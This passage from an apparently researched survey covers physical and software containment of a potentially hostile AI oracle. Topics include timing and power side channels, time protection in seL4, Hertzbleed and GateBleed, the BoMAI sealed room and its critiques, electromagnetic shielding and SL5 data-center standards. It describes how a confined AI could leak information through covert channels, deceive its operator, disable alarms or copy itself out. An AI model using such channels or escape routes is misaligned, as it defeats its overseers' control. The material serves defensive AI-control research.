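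They also have an advantage, because the software that runs a neural network treats the model's parameters and all its intermediate results only as data. If that software obeys the three rules for all of this data, even a hostile model can't change which instructions the computer executes or which addresses it reads. The engineers can check this without understanding what the model is doing.

### Compilers and the machine code they produce

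A compiler translates code written in languages such as C into machine code and optimizes it to run faster. Some of these optimizations restore the shortcuts that the programmer removed. Intel warns that GCC, a widely used compiler, may add an early exit to the constant-time comparison unless the programmer marks the variable to prevent it. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) investigated how modern compiler optimizations break such protections in *Breaking Bad*.

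Pornin describes a function in the cryptographic library BearSSL that overwrites one array with another only if a secret number isn't zero. The function does this test with arithmetic so that the compiler won't turn it into a branch. This worked when the library was written, around 2015, but a recent version of the compiler Clang converts the arithmetic back into a plain test and skips the copying when the number is zero. A more elaborate way of hiding the test works against that version, but it makes the program slower, and a later compiler may undo it too.

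Pornin doesn't expect writing machine code by hand to solve the problem for long, because processors increasingly translate and rearrange the code they receive, using methods that manufacturers keep secret. This argument is strongest for a library that has to run on millions of different machines. An oracle's operators can choose one processor, fix the compiler version and inspect the machine code once, but they still depend on what happens inside the chip.

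### Hertzbleed: data that change the clock speed

A processor lowers its clock speed when it would otherwise exceed its power or temperature limits. Its power draw depends partly on the data it processes, since flipping a bit takes energy. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that data can therefore change a program's duration even when its instructions stay the same.

On an Intel i7-9700, the researchers repeated a simple instruction on all cores and changed only its input, which contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The clock alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz in every case, but it spent more time at the lower speed when the input had more ones. Although the two speeds differ by only about 2%, they recovered complete keys over a network from constant-time libraries, taking 36 hours for Cloudflare's and 89 hours for Microsoft's. They also used the effect to build a covert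 channel.

SIKE, the encryption method in those libraries, has since proved insecure for unrelated reasons, but the leak is more general. The researchers' website, Hertzbleed, describes follow-up attacks on other encryption methods and on images in a web browser. It also mentions independent work showing that a GPU's calculations can change its clock speed.

Cloudflare and Microsoft responded by checking incoming messages for the unusual values the attack needed, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11%. The more general remedy is to turn off frequency boost, the feature that lets a processor run above its base speed. The six processors in the study have base speeds 30% to 49% below their maximum speeds. The loss under sustained load is smaller. In a heavy arithmetic test, the i7-9700 settled at 3.9 to 4.0 GHz, so fixing it at its base speed of 3.0 GHz would make it about 24% slower.

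The researchers advised against turning off boost because it hurts performance, and warned that the clock on some systems may still vary with the data. On the blog cr.yp.to (2023), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argued for turning boost off by default. He reasoned that a published attack shows only the minimum an attacker can do, so users should cut the link between power and clock speed without waiting for the next demonstration. A participant in *HertzBleed*, an online discussion of the attack, had run servers at constant speed for years and doubted that the warnings about performance came from measurements of whole systems.

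Bernstein's advice is more useful for an oracle than the patches are, because a hostile model might influence the numbers in its own calculation, and therefore the power draw, in many ways that a check on incoming messages would miss.

### GateBleed: an AI unit that wakes up slowly

Power management can still affect timing when the clock speed is fixed. Intel's recent server processors contain a unit for AI arithmetic, the Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which switches off in stages when idle. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that a single AMX instruction can take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer after the unit has been idle. A program on the same processor core can therefore detect whether another program has used the unit recently.

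This delay exposed private facts about AI models. Some networks stop calculating early when they are confident, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. The delay revealed with 81% accuracy whether an example was in the training data of one language model, and with over 99% accuracy for an image classifier. In another model, it revealed with 100% accuracy which specialized part had processed an input.

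The researchers measured what it costs to hold the unit in a fixed state, or to reset it whenever the processor switches programs:

| Treatment of the AMX unit | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully on | 12% | None |
| Locked one stage down | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Locked two stages down | 5% | 11.1% |
| Locked in its coldest state | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, under 10 switches a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
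| Reset at each switch, near 1,000 a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. These remedies deal only with the wake-up delay, so a network that stops early still takes less time to run, whatever state the unit is in.

### Time protection in an operating system

Programs that share a processor can also signal to each other through the traces they leave in it. A sender fills part of the cache with its own data, which pushes out a receiver's data. When the receiver runs again, it can detect this because some of its data takes longer to read. Other parts of the processor that store recent activity, such as the branch predictor, can be used in the same way.

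Ge and colleagues built defenses against this into an experimental version of the seL4 kernel and called the result time protection. It combines several measures:

- The kernel assigns memory so that each group of programs uses a separate part of the large caches.
- Each group gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code also leaves traces in the cache.
- At each switch between groups, the kernel clears the small caches and other stored state inside the processor core.
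- It pads every switch to the same duration.
- Each group can receive only its own interrupts, the signals by which devices and timers demand attention. Otherwise a sender could set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn.

The researchers then acted as both sender and receiver on an Intel and an Arm processor. They estimated how much information one use of each channel carried, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to leak a little. To measure this effect, they shuffled the measurements to remove any real connection and recalculated the leak. An estimate above the resulting noise limit is evidence of a real channel.

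| Channel | Before | After | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, small data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Intel, shared kernel code | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Arm, small data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, time between the receiver's turns | 1,400 | 210 | 237 |

Most of the channels shrank to the noise level. The clear exception was Intel's second-level cache, where Ge and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's noise limit of 4.1.

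The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The leak is below the noise limit, but the noise was so large that the test could have missed a channel of 0.2 bits per use.

Small leaks also add up when a channel is fast. The kernel-code channel allowed one use every 2 milliseconds and originally carried 395 bits per second. The researchers consider a leak below 1 millibit per use closed or negligible. But if the remaining 0.6 millibits per use is real, it amounts to 0.3 bits per second, or about 26,000 bits a day. That is minor for a cloud customer worried about spying by other customers, but it would easily exceed the 5-bit limit for a low-bandwidth oracle.

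The protection adds little overhead. Clearing the core raised the time for a switch on the Intel machine from about 0.2 to 30 microseconds, and padding extended it to 58.8. With one switch every 10 milliseconds, that uses about 0.6% of the processor's time. Clearing all the caches instead would take 271 microseconds before any padding. In tests with a hostile program on the same core, the worst slowdown was 5.5%, for a program restricted to half the cache. It fell to 0.4% when the program had three-quarters of the cache. One program on the Arm machine ran 2% faster with half the cache than without protection, because the other program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

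Time protection doesn't close the channel through the memory bus, the shared connection between processor cores and memory. Operators must therefore let only one group of programs run at a time across the whole machine to confine a hostile sender. This restriction would lose a cloud company much of its business, but an oracle's operators could reserve a machine for the oracle.

### An instruction that clears the core

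Ge and colleagues' Intel machine had no instruction for clearing its small caches separately, so they had to load enough other data to displace the contents. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added a suitable instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source processor design and tested three versions of it.

The first version cleared the caches, the branch predictors and the other components that attackers usually exploit. It reduced the leak through one type of data cache from 1,629 to 10.7 millibits, against a noise limit of 1.6. The second version also cleared smaller components, such as the pseudo-random number generator that selects which cache entry to replace. In one test it still leaked 248 millibits. The clearing signal reached different components at slightly different times, so information could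 survive by moving from a component that had not yet been cleared into one that had.

The third version instead clears everything in the core except a short list of contents that programs need, so the designers don't have to identify every component that might leak. Nine of ten measurements were at or below the noise limit, and the tenth was 13.5 millibits, just above its limit of 13.4. With ten tests at the 95% level, at least one would exceed the limit by chance about 40% of the time.

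Without padding, the varying time needed for clearing opened a new channel of nearly 8 bits per switch, so the researchers padded the whole switch to 22,000 clock cycles. They calculated an overhead of 2.1% for a 1 GHz processor making 1,000 switches a second, or 0.3% with a cache that never holds unsaved changes. The paper gives the extra chip area as 0.13% in one place and 0.4% in another.

The prototype was a simple in-order core that ran at 50 MHz. Wistoff and colleagues expect the same approach to work on more complex processors, although separating what a program needs from what the designers can erase may be harder there.

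### Machine-checked proofs

Measurements can only test the channels that someone thought to measure. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that time protection blocks all channels through the processor's hidden state, including untested ones.

The researchers consider the set of all addresses that a program *might* touch. If the set stays within the program's own part of the cache, the order in which the program accesses memory doesn't matter, so the proof can cover every possible order, including any that an undocumented circuit might produce. A direct proof would have to predict the exact order, and processor designers don't publish enough detail for that.

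They proved that no information passes between the groups if a kernel's existing security proof also tracks these sets of addresses and the hardware clears and separates its state as specified. The work of connecting this result to seL4's existing proofs, which run to over a million lines, was unfinished in 2023. It had already revealed, however, that one of Ge and colleagues' measures, loading the kernel's remaining shared data into the cache at each switch, doesn't reliably put the cache into a known state.

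Buckley and colleagues also repeated the kernel-code experiment on the new processor. The leak was 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits, equal to the noise limit, with separate copies.

The proof covers a single core and groups of programs that never communicate. An oracle has to receive questions and deliver answers, so its operators would need the proof extended to cover permitted messages. One difficulty is that the time it takes to send a message may depend on the recipient's state. An oracle could then signal to the program that sends its questions, much as the high side of Moskowitz and Kang's pump could signal through acknowledgments.

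All this work concerns timing on shared processors. Wistoff and colleagues exclude power draw, and Buckley and colleagues also exclude temperature, electromagnetic emissions and sound. Time protection also does not stop a program from finishing early, which Buckley and colleagues consider the program's responsibility. For an oracle, time protection may be most useful for protecting the small program that releases answers at a fixed time. If the two share a processor, time protection keeps the oracle from speeding that program up or slowing it down.

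### Fixed and variable work in a language model

The rules of constant-time programming also apply on GPUs, where large language models mainly run, and much of the models' computation already follows them. In a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, every token passes through the same layers and weights. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, whatever the token is.

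Attention, the step in which the model relates a new token to the earlier ones, takes more work as the text grows. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes about half a million operations for each earlier token. That adds 3% to the total after 1,000 tokens and 26% after 8,000. This extra work depends on the number of tokens, not their content, so fixing the length of the text also fixes the amount of extra work.

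Several features that make models faster do let the content affect the work:

- Answer length varies from one reply to the next.
- Expert routing sends each token through only a few specialized parts of the model, called experts.
- Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Predictable text goes faster because more of the draft survives.
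- Caching skips work that the server has saved from an earlier prompt.
- Early exit stops the calculation at a middle layer when the model seems confident.

Operators can hide each kind of variation by always doing the maximum work. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimated the figure for experts in the table, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Feature | Typical case | Equalized case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
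| Answer length | 200 tokens | Always 1,000 tokens | 5 times the tokens |
| Expert routing | 2 of 16 experts | All 16 experts | Up to 8 times the running time |
| Speculative decoding | 3 tokens per pass | 1 token per pass | 3 times the passes |
| Caching | 100 new tokens after 10,000 saved ones | All 10,100 tokens | 101 times the tokens to read |
| Early exit | 20 of 32 layers | All 32 layers | 1.6 times the layers |

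If the effects multiply, equalizing answer length, experts and speculative decoding together would take up to 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 times as long. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider running all the experts impractical for busy AI systems, even without the other measures.

Some compromises for experts add less overhead. The routing leak in those experiments arose because some models have experts of different sizes or use more experts for some tokens than for others. If every token goes through the same number of equal-sized experts, the total arithmetic stays the same, although the computer still reads different parts of memory.

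The experts can also receive uneven numbers of tokens. Suppose a server processes 512 tokens together and sends each to 2 of 16 experts, so that each expert receives 64 on average. The operators could give every expert exactly 80 places and fill the empty ones with dummy data. This adds 25% to the experts' work, far less than running all of them on every token. But if more than 80 tokens are sent to the same expert, some must skip it, which may make the answer worse. One user's answer would then depend on what other users had asked, which is an inward channel. Running one request at a time removes the influence of other users but wastes much of the GPU's capacity.

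The simplest choice is a dense model with a fixed answer length and no early exit, speculative decoding or shared caches. The main drawback is lost efficiency, because a dense model that uses the same compute per token as a mixture-of-experts model has far fewer parameters and is usually less capable. Even with this design, power draw still varies with the numbers being processed.

### What a flat power profile costs

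AI training sites provide the best evidence about holding power steady at large scale, although they do it for the sake of the electricity grid. At Meta's 83,000-GPU data center, for instance, dummy arithmetic barely slowed the training software but used extra electricity.

Filling a GPU's pauses with dummy work raises the electricity bill by an amount that depends on how long the pauses last. Suppose a GPU draws 700 W while computing and 140 W while waiting, and that it waits 10% of the time. Its average draw is 644 W. Dummy work during the pauses raises this to a constant 700 W, an increase of 8.7%.

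A battery or capacitor bank can smooth the same pattern with much less waste by charging during the pauses and discharging during the work. The power drawn from the supply would then stay at 644 W, apart from equipment losses. If each pause lasts a tenth of a second, the battery or capacitor bank needs to store only about 50 joules per GPU.

Storage can't economically hide longer changes. If a job ends and its GPU sits idle for an hour, storage has to absorb about 0.5 kWh. For 83,000 GPUs that is 42 MWh, and the storage would still be full at the end of the hour. Hiding whether a site is working at all therefore requires dummy work or some other load that burns the surplus.

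At Meta's maximum of 800 W of dummy work per GPU, filling pauses that take up 10% of the time would use an average of 6.6 MW. That is 58 GWh a year, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $70 per MWh. If the operators also wanted to hide that the site was idle half the time, the average would rise to 33 MW and the annual bill to about $20 million. If each GPU costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the site spends about $500 million a year on GPUs alone, so a nearly flat power profile would add only a few percent to the cost of the hardware.

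A power profile flat enough for the grid can still carry a message. Suppose a program can vary the site's power with a standard deviation of 1 MW, less than 1% of the site's 150 MW, and the other equipment adds random variation of the same size. By the formula for noisy channels, each independent reading can carry up to half a bit. A meter that takes one such reading per second could receive up to 1,800 bits an hour.

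## Physical shielding: proposed boxes and measured enclosures

Software can't keep a computer's heat, sound and radio waves completely steady, so the remaining option is to block them with a physical enclosure. Writers on AI confinement have proposed very strong enclosures, while engineers have built and measured more modest ones, mostly for governments.

### An agent whose reward ends when the door opens

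Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes the most detailed box in the AI literature, designed for Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a theoretical agent that learns from rewards. BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A series of these exchanges forms an episode, which ends when the operator opens the door or time runs out. If the operator opens the door early, BoMAI receives zero reward for each remaining exchange.

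An ordinary reward-seeking agent has a reason to seize power, because it could then control its own reward. BoMAI maximizes reward only for the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the operator has already given every reward for the episode, so power outside the room wouldn't increase BoMAI's reward. The low-bandwidth oracle also depends on a single-episode reward, but it limits how much the AI can write. BoMAI can write at length because the room delays the effects of its words until the episode's rewards have been given.

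This argument fails if the box leaks. If radio signals could pass through the wall in both directions, BoMAI could ask an accomplice outside to send a signal that changed the reward stored in the computer. BoMAI could then gain reward within the episode by influencing the outside world.

BoMAI must also *believe* that outside influence is useless. It learns models of the world from experience and acts on the most probable one. One model might equate the reward with what the operator enters, and another with whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if someone changes that number after the episode. The two models make identical predictions unless someone tampers with the memory, so experience without tampering can't rule out the second. An agent that acted on the second model might trick the operator into having the number changed.

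Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize memory use. A model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, with β between 0 and 1. If β = 0.5, needing 20 extra cells reduces the starting weight by a factor of about a million. In a sealed room, a model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterward, when memory carries no penalty. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to track them during the episode, which should take more cells. If it always takes more, the probability that BoMAI eventually acts only on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. In a leaky room, even an accurate and harmless model might have to track the outside world during the episode, and it would then lose its advantage.

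The evidence for the assumption about memory is limited. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), compares neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. Networks for tasks with two or three state variables had layers of 8 to 20 units, while the largest, for a task with 24 variables, had 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory, but the proof requires a much stronger claim.

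The guarantee also concerns only the long run. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a critical forum post, describes an imaginary angel that blocks every takeover attempt until BoMAI learns that they gain it nothing. The angel would have to block only a finite number of attempts, but without it the first might succeed. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but their argument for this is informal. BoMAI can't run on any real computer, because it would have to simulate the entire world.

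### A room of glass, vacuum and concrete

The physical sketch has five layers, from the inside out:

- a glass box that contains only the operator and some clothes
- a near-vacuum
- a concrete box, with the computer, its screen and a set of lasers in the inner wall
- a second near-vacuum
- an outer concrete box inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves

The operator reads the screen through the glass and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's, and think a nation or a large company could easily afford the box.

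Sound can't cross a vacuum, but vibrations can travel through the support that holds up the glass box. The inner part of the support therefore damps vibrations, and the outer part adds random ones to mask whatever is left. The amount of noise needed depends on how much energy anyone inside could put into a signal.

A simple version of the calculation follows from the formula for noisy channels. However clever the code, each bit must reach the receiver with at least 0.69·*N*₀ of energy, where *N*₀ is the noise power per hertz. If the support passes a fraction *a* of the energy *E* available inside, the total leak is at most

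*aE*/(0.69·*N*₀) bits.

A person doing 100 watts of physical work for an hour expends 360 kJ. If the damping lets through one part in 10 billion of that energy, about 5.2 watts of noise spread over a 100 kHz band limits the hour's leak to one bit. A 1 kW computer would need 52 watts of noise, and a 100 MW cluster would need 5.2 megawatts. These figures are for the worst case, in which the sender turns all its energy into vibration. Cohen suggested capping the computer's power draw because the noise needed rises with it.

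Cohen and colleagues also considered neutrinos and gravitational waves as carriers. Neutrinos pass through the whole structure, but a typical person blocks only one every few years, far too few to make a signal. Gravitational waves from a moving person are too weak to detect.

### Objections to the box

One commenter on the design pointed out that people can prove a leak impossible only under a particular model of physics. A superintelligent AI might understand physics better than people do. Cohen replied that a proof is still useful if its physical assumptions are very likely to be true, and thought it unlikely that a person or computer with limited energy could send information by some unknown means.

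The same commenter noted that the boundary would also enclose the power supply, cooling, air supply, and input and output devices, all of which an AI might exploit. Cohen proposed putting the computer and its power supply in the inner concrete wall, behind the second vacuum and the Faraday cage. The operator could have an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor.

*How BoMAI Might fail* adds that the computer's own sound and radiation can reach the pressure sensors, so the AI might disable the alarm before anything breached the wall. The post also describes a leak that walls can't stop, in which the operator leaves with whatever ideas the AI has planted and a persuasive argument for obeying AIs could spread from there.

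The commenter who raised unknown physics also argued that the box needn't be secure if the AI doesn't want to get out, and that the AI's motives don't matter if it can't. On this view, BoMAI's safety depends mainly on its short horizon, and the wall only has to be harder to defeat than the operator's judgment. Cohen maintained that BoMAI is truly boxed, though the paper also argues that BoMAI's belief that it can earn no reward after the door opens is enough to remove its ambition. The short horizon does seem to matter most. But the belief is true only while the wall keeps outside events from affecting the reward, so the wall must hold for at least one episode at a time.

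The design also limits which questions are useful. In the discussion of Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer "no" even if the correct answer were "yes", because a "yes" would send the operator out of the room and end its reward. Paul Christiano objected more generally that such a system produces answers that look good to a person, which may not be good answers. Cohen replied that operators could safely adjust the setup until the answers improved, provided that BoMAI had no ambitions outside the room.

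### Ice, batteries and the size of the machine

Ice on the floor could absorb the heat of a small machine. Melting a kilogram of ice takes 334 kJ, and a 1 kW computer gives off 3,600 kJ an hour, so it would melt about 11 kg an hour, or 86 kg in an eight-hour episode. The operator's body heat would melt about another kilogram an hour. In Cohen's layout, a vacuum separates the computer from the operator's ice, but the concrete could absorb the computer's heat. Ten tonnes of concrete would warm by only about 3°C in eight hours if the heat spread evenly. Batteries weighing around 40 kg could supply the electricity.

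A server with eight GPUs that draws 10 kW would melt 108 kg of ice an hour, which is awkward but possible. A 100 MW cluster would melt about 300 kg a second, or 26,000 tonnes a day, and storing an hour's electricity for it would take 500 tonnes of batteries. Cooling it with water that warms by 10°C would take 2.4 tonnes of water a second. Full isolation therefore suits small machines, while large ones need cables and pipes through the wall, and each opening is a possible channel.

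Disconnecting a computer from every network, known as air-gapping, does not close these openings. *The AGI Containment Problem* warned that an air-gapped AI could still communicate with outside observers by adjusting details of its computation, because the hardware emits radio waves as it works. Technology to prevent this existed when the paper appeared in 2016, but its main users were military.

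### What a metal wall blocks

Engineers rate an enclosure by its shielding effectiveness in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB of shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth. To test an enclosure, they put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then compare the reading with one taken at the same distance without the wall. They repeat the test at many frequencies, because a wall that blocks one frequency may let another through.

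A radio wave makes currents flow in metal, and these turn its energy into heat. The wave loses about 8.7 dB for each "skin depth" it travels, and the skin depth shrinks with the square root of the frequency. For a copper sheet 1 mm thick, absorption alone gives these values:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 6.6 mm | 1.3 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.66 mm | 13 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.066 mm | 130 dB |
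| 100 MHz | 0.0066 mm | 1,300 dB |

A cage that blocks radio waves may barely weaken slowly changing magnetic fields, because its surface reflects much of the radio waves but little of those fields. MIRI's survey of data-center side channels cites measurements in which magnetic fields below about 200 Hz got through a centimeter of copper, while those at 100 kHz did not.

No real enclosure provides 1,300 dB, because radio waves leak through door seams, vents and cable holes much more easily than through the metal. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some enclosures designed to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification, achieve 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. A honeycomb of metal tubes can let air through while keeping most radio waves in, because each tube blocks waves that are too long to fit inside it. A tube 1 cm wide blocks frequencies below about 17 GHz, and if it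 is 4 cm long, it weakens those far below that limit by more than 120 dB. Because AI racks need so much air, power and optical cable, MIRI proposes a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure with conduits that turn at least two right angles.

Even 100 dB of shielding leaves some channel capacity. Suppose that, without shielding, a sender's signal would reach an outside receiver 100 times as strong as the background noise, over a band 1 GHz wide. The channel could then carry up to 6.7 billion bits per second. A 100 dB enclosure reduces this to 14 bits per second, or more than a million bits a day. Real equipment would fall well short of that limit, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the full 14 bits per second.

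### Masking noise, filters and distance

Adding masking noise outside the wall can lower the ceiling further, to about 1.2 bits a day in the same example if the noise is a million times as strong as the background. The wall weakens noise from a jammer inside the enclosure as much as it weakens the signal, so against an outside listener the two together protect only about as well as the stronger one would alone. Cohen's support puts damping first and noise second, which is the better order. MIRI's design puts jammers inside the enclosure, where they disrupt communication between racks without disturbing radios in the neighborhood.

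The noise also has to be unpredictable, since a receiver with the pattern could subtract it. Defenders can give the pattern to their own sensors so that they can subtract the noise and detect any signals hidden under it. Ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of known noise this way.

Power cables need filters, which pass the 50 or 60 Hz current that runs the machines and block faster variations. Filters sold for emission security typically still pass signals in the kilohertz range, and tighter ones would waste power. MIRI calculates that a 10 kHz gap in the filtering would let each cable leak 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second, and a group of eight racks may have 64 cables. Adding masking noise to each cable could cut the rate to tens of bits per second. Filters cannot hide slow changes in average power, so operators must also keep the power draw flat.

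Distance is the simplest defense. In open air, a radio signal loses 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, so matching a 100 dB enclosure would mean moving a listener from 1 meter away to 100 km. Slow magnetic fields, which metal blocks least effectively, lose 60 dB for every tenfold increase, so a fence that keeps listeners 100 meters away instead of 1 meter weakens the field that reaches them by 120 dB.

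Researchers have measured leaks through most of these paths. The rates below are orders of magnitude from experiments that MIRI surveyed.

| Path | Bits per second | Effect of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, from ordinary computer parts | Hundreds of thousands at close range | About 100 dB from a good enclosure |
| Power lines, from ordinary computer parts | About 1,000 | Filters and noise leave tens of bits per second per cable |
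| Magnetic fields | 5 to 100 | Thin metal does little, but distance helps |
| Sound in air, from purpose-built devices | Hundreds of thousands | About 88 dB from one metal panel, 15–25 dB from each right-angle bend |
| Sound in solid metal, from purpose-built devices | Millions | Air gaps and vibration isolation interrupt the path |

Heat changes so slowly that MIRI proposes no separate defense against it. Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals, so the survey suggests breaking the continuous column by letting the water fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure.

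### Emission-security standards

TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying and controlling unintentional emissions that reveal what equipment is processing. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, traces the problem to the Second World War, when Bell Labs engineers testing an encrypting teletypewriter saw a distant oscilloscope react. One of them found that the oscilloscope's trace revealed the unencrypted message. The government has since relied on distance, shielding, filtering, and running many machines at once to mask emissions.

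The public knows little about the limits that equipment must meet. Jaikaran and Benson report that the technical specifications are not public, and found no uniform policy across federal agencies. An unclassified 1986 audit of the Defense Department's program does not appear to have evaluated how well the countermeasures worked. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, lists its laboratory test standard as confidential. Cryptome (1999) posted a transcription of a released US test standard, TEMPEST/1-92, with sections on planning tests and recording emissions. Where TEMPEST rules apply, a US defense checklist, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), requires a certified specialist to assess the site and recommend countermeasures, but doesn't prescribe a particular wall.

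This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a TEMPEST-rated room would contain a hostile AI. TEMPEST's focus on unintentional emissions is also a problem, because a deliberate sender could leak far more.

Jaikaran and Benson observe that cloud data centers already get some protection as a side benefit, because many computers mask one another's emissions and sit in guarded buildings far from listeners. Running an oracle on its own reserved machine helps against timing channels but would lose this masking. Jaikaran and Benson also describe hardening as expensive. According to the SANS Institute, the high price of TEMPEST certification for private companies led to a cheaper and somewhat less secure standard called ZONE.

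### What AI data-center standards require

Security standards for AI data centers mainly aim to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, introduced the term Security Level 5, or SL5, for protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers. A summary of the report's attack categories by the law firm Hogan Lovells includes side channels that reveal the key protecting the weights.

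Protecting a key requires much tighter shielding than protecting the weights directly. At 5 bits per second, the low end of the magnetic experiments, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take about 3,500 years, while copying a 256-bit key would take 51 seconds. RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to protecting algorithms, which can also be far smaller than weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, published building requirements in March 2026. The draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main shielding requirements are:

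- continuous walls, floors and ceilings with soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes demand them
- radio shielding around every area that holds protected information
- dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can analyze the computation through the power line
- racks that meet NSA 94-106 for machines that process protected models
- wired equipment only, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones

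Thiergart and colleagues want companies to plan these features years ahead, because nobody can add them at short notice. MIRI is more optimistic about retrofitting, but its design tolerates a few kilobits per second of leakage, which would be far too much to keep a cryptographic key secret.

The draft leaves open whether racks need the full NSA attenuation or a reduced level, and whether to isolate protected machines by rack, room or building. It also lists how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an unsolved question. These systems need openings in the shielding, which large clusters can't avoid. The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

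Government guidance is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson drafted preliminary guidance for NIST in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), suggests that this guidance may eventually shape federal purchasing requirements. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends both a standard that becomes stricter in phases and public funding for research on hardening AI chips against side channels.

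The best available cost figures come from MIRI's three-week study. Materials for the enclosure, filters, jammers and sensors around eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The steel sheet would cost less than $500, and the power filters would probably cost the most. If eight racks draw about 1 MW, materials for a 100 MW site would cost $3.5 million to $15 million. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

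Those estimates assume mass production and a leakage target in kilobits per second. Leakage over a 1 GHz-wide radio band stays below 1 kilobit per second if the signal arrives at least 62 dB weaker than the noise. Keeping it below one bit a day requires a signal 141 dB weaker than the noise, and MIRI's estimate doesn't cover the extra 79 dB of attenuation.

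## Language-model services that pad, batch or disguise their traffic

An enclosed oracle still has to send out its answers, and most AI systems send theirs over the internet. Since 2024, several commercial language-model services have changed their traffic so that it reveals less. Researchers have tested these changes by attacking the altered traffic, so these services provide the best evidence of what partial measures achieve in practice.

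The services encrypt their answers with TLS, the standard encryption of the web, which hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Most services also stream their answers, sending each token as the model produces it. Anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see packet sizes that vary with token length and gaps between packets that vary with the model's speed. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an answer about Portugal that began with packets of 95 and 93 bytes. Subtracting 91 bytes of formatting leaves 4 and 2, the lengths of the tokens "Port" and "ug".

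### Padding and timing attacks in 2024

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used language models to guess the text of an assistant's responses from the sequence of token lengths. Under ideal conditions, their system reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs models for its customers and relays traffic to other companies' models, found that the accuracy varied widely with the prompt and the model. In response to the attack, it still added a field of random length to every streamed token in March 2024, which didn't require customers to change their software.

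Random padding hides the length of a single token much better than the average length over many tokens. Suppose it adds between 0 and 36 characters to each token, with each number equally likely. An observer's estimate of one token's length is then uncertain by about 11 characters, which is longer than most tokens. Over an answer of 500 tokens, the estimate of the average length is uncertain by only about half a character. Padding also doesn't stop an observer from counting the packets or timing the gaps between them.

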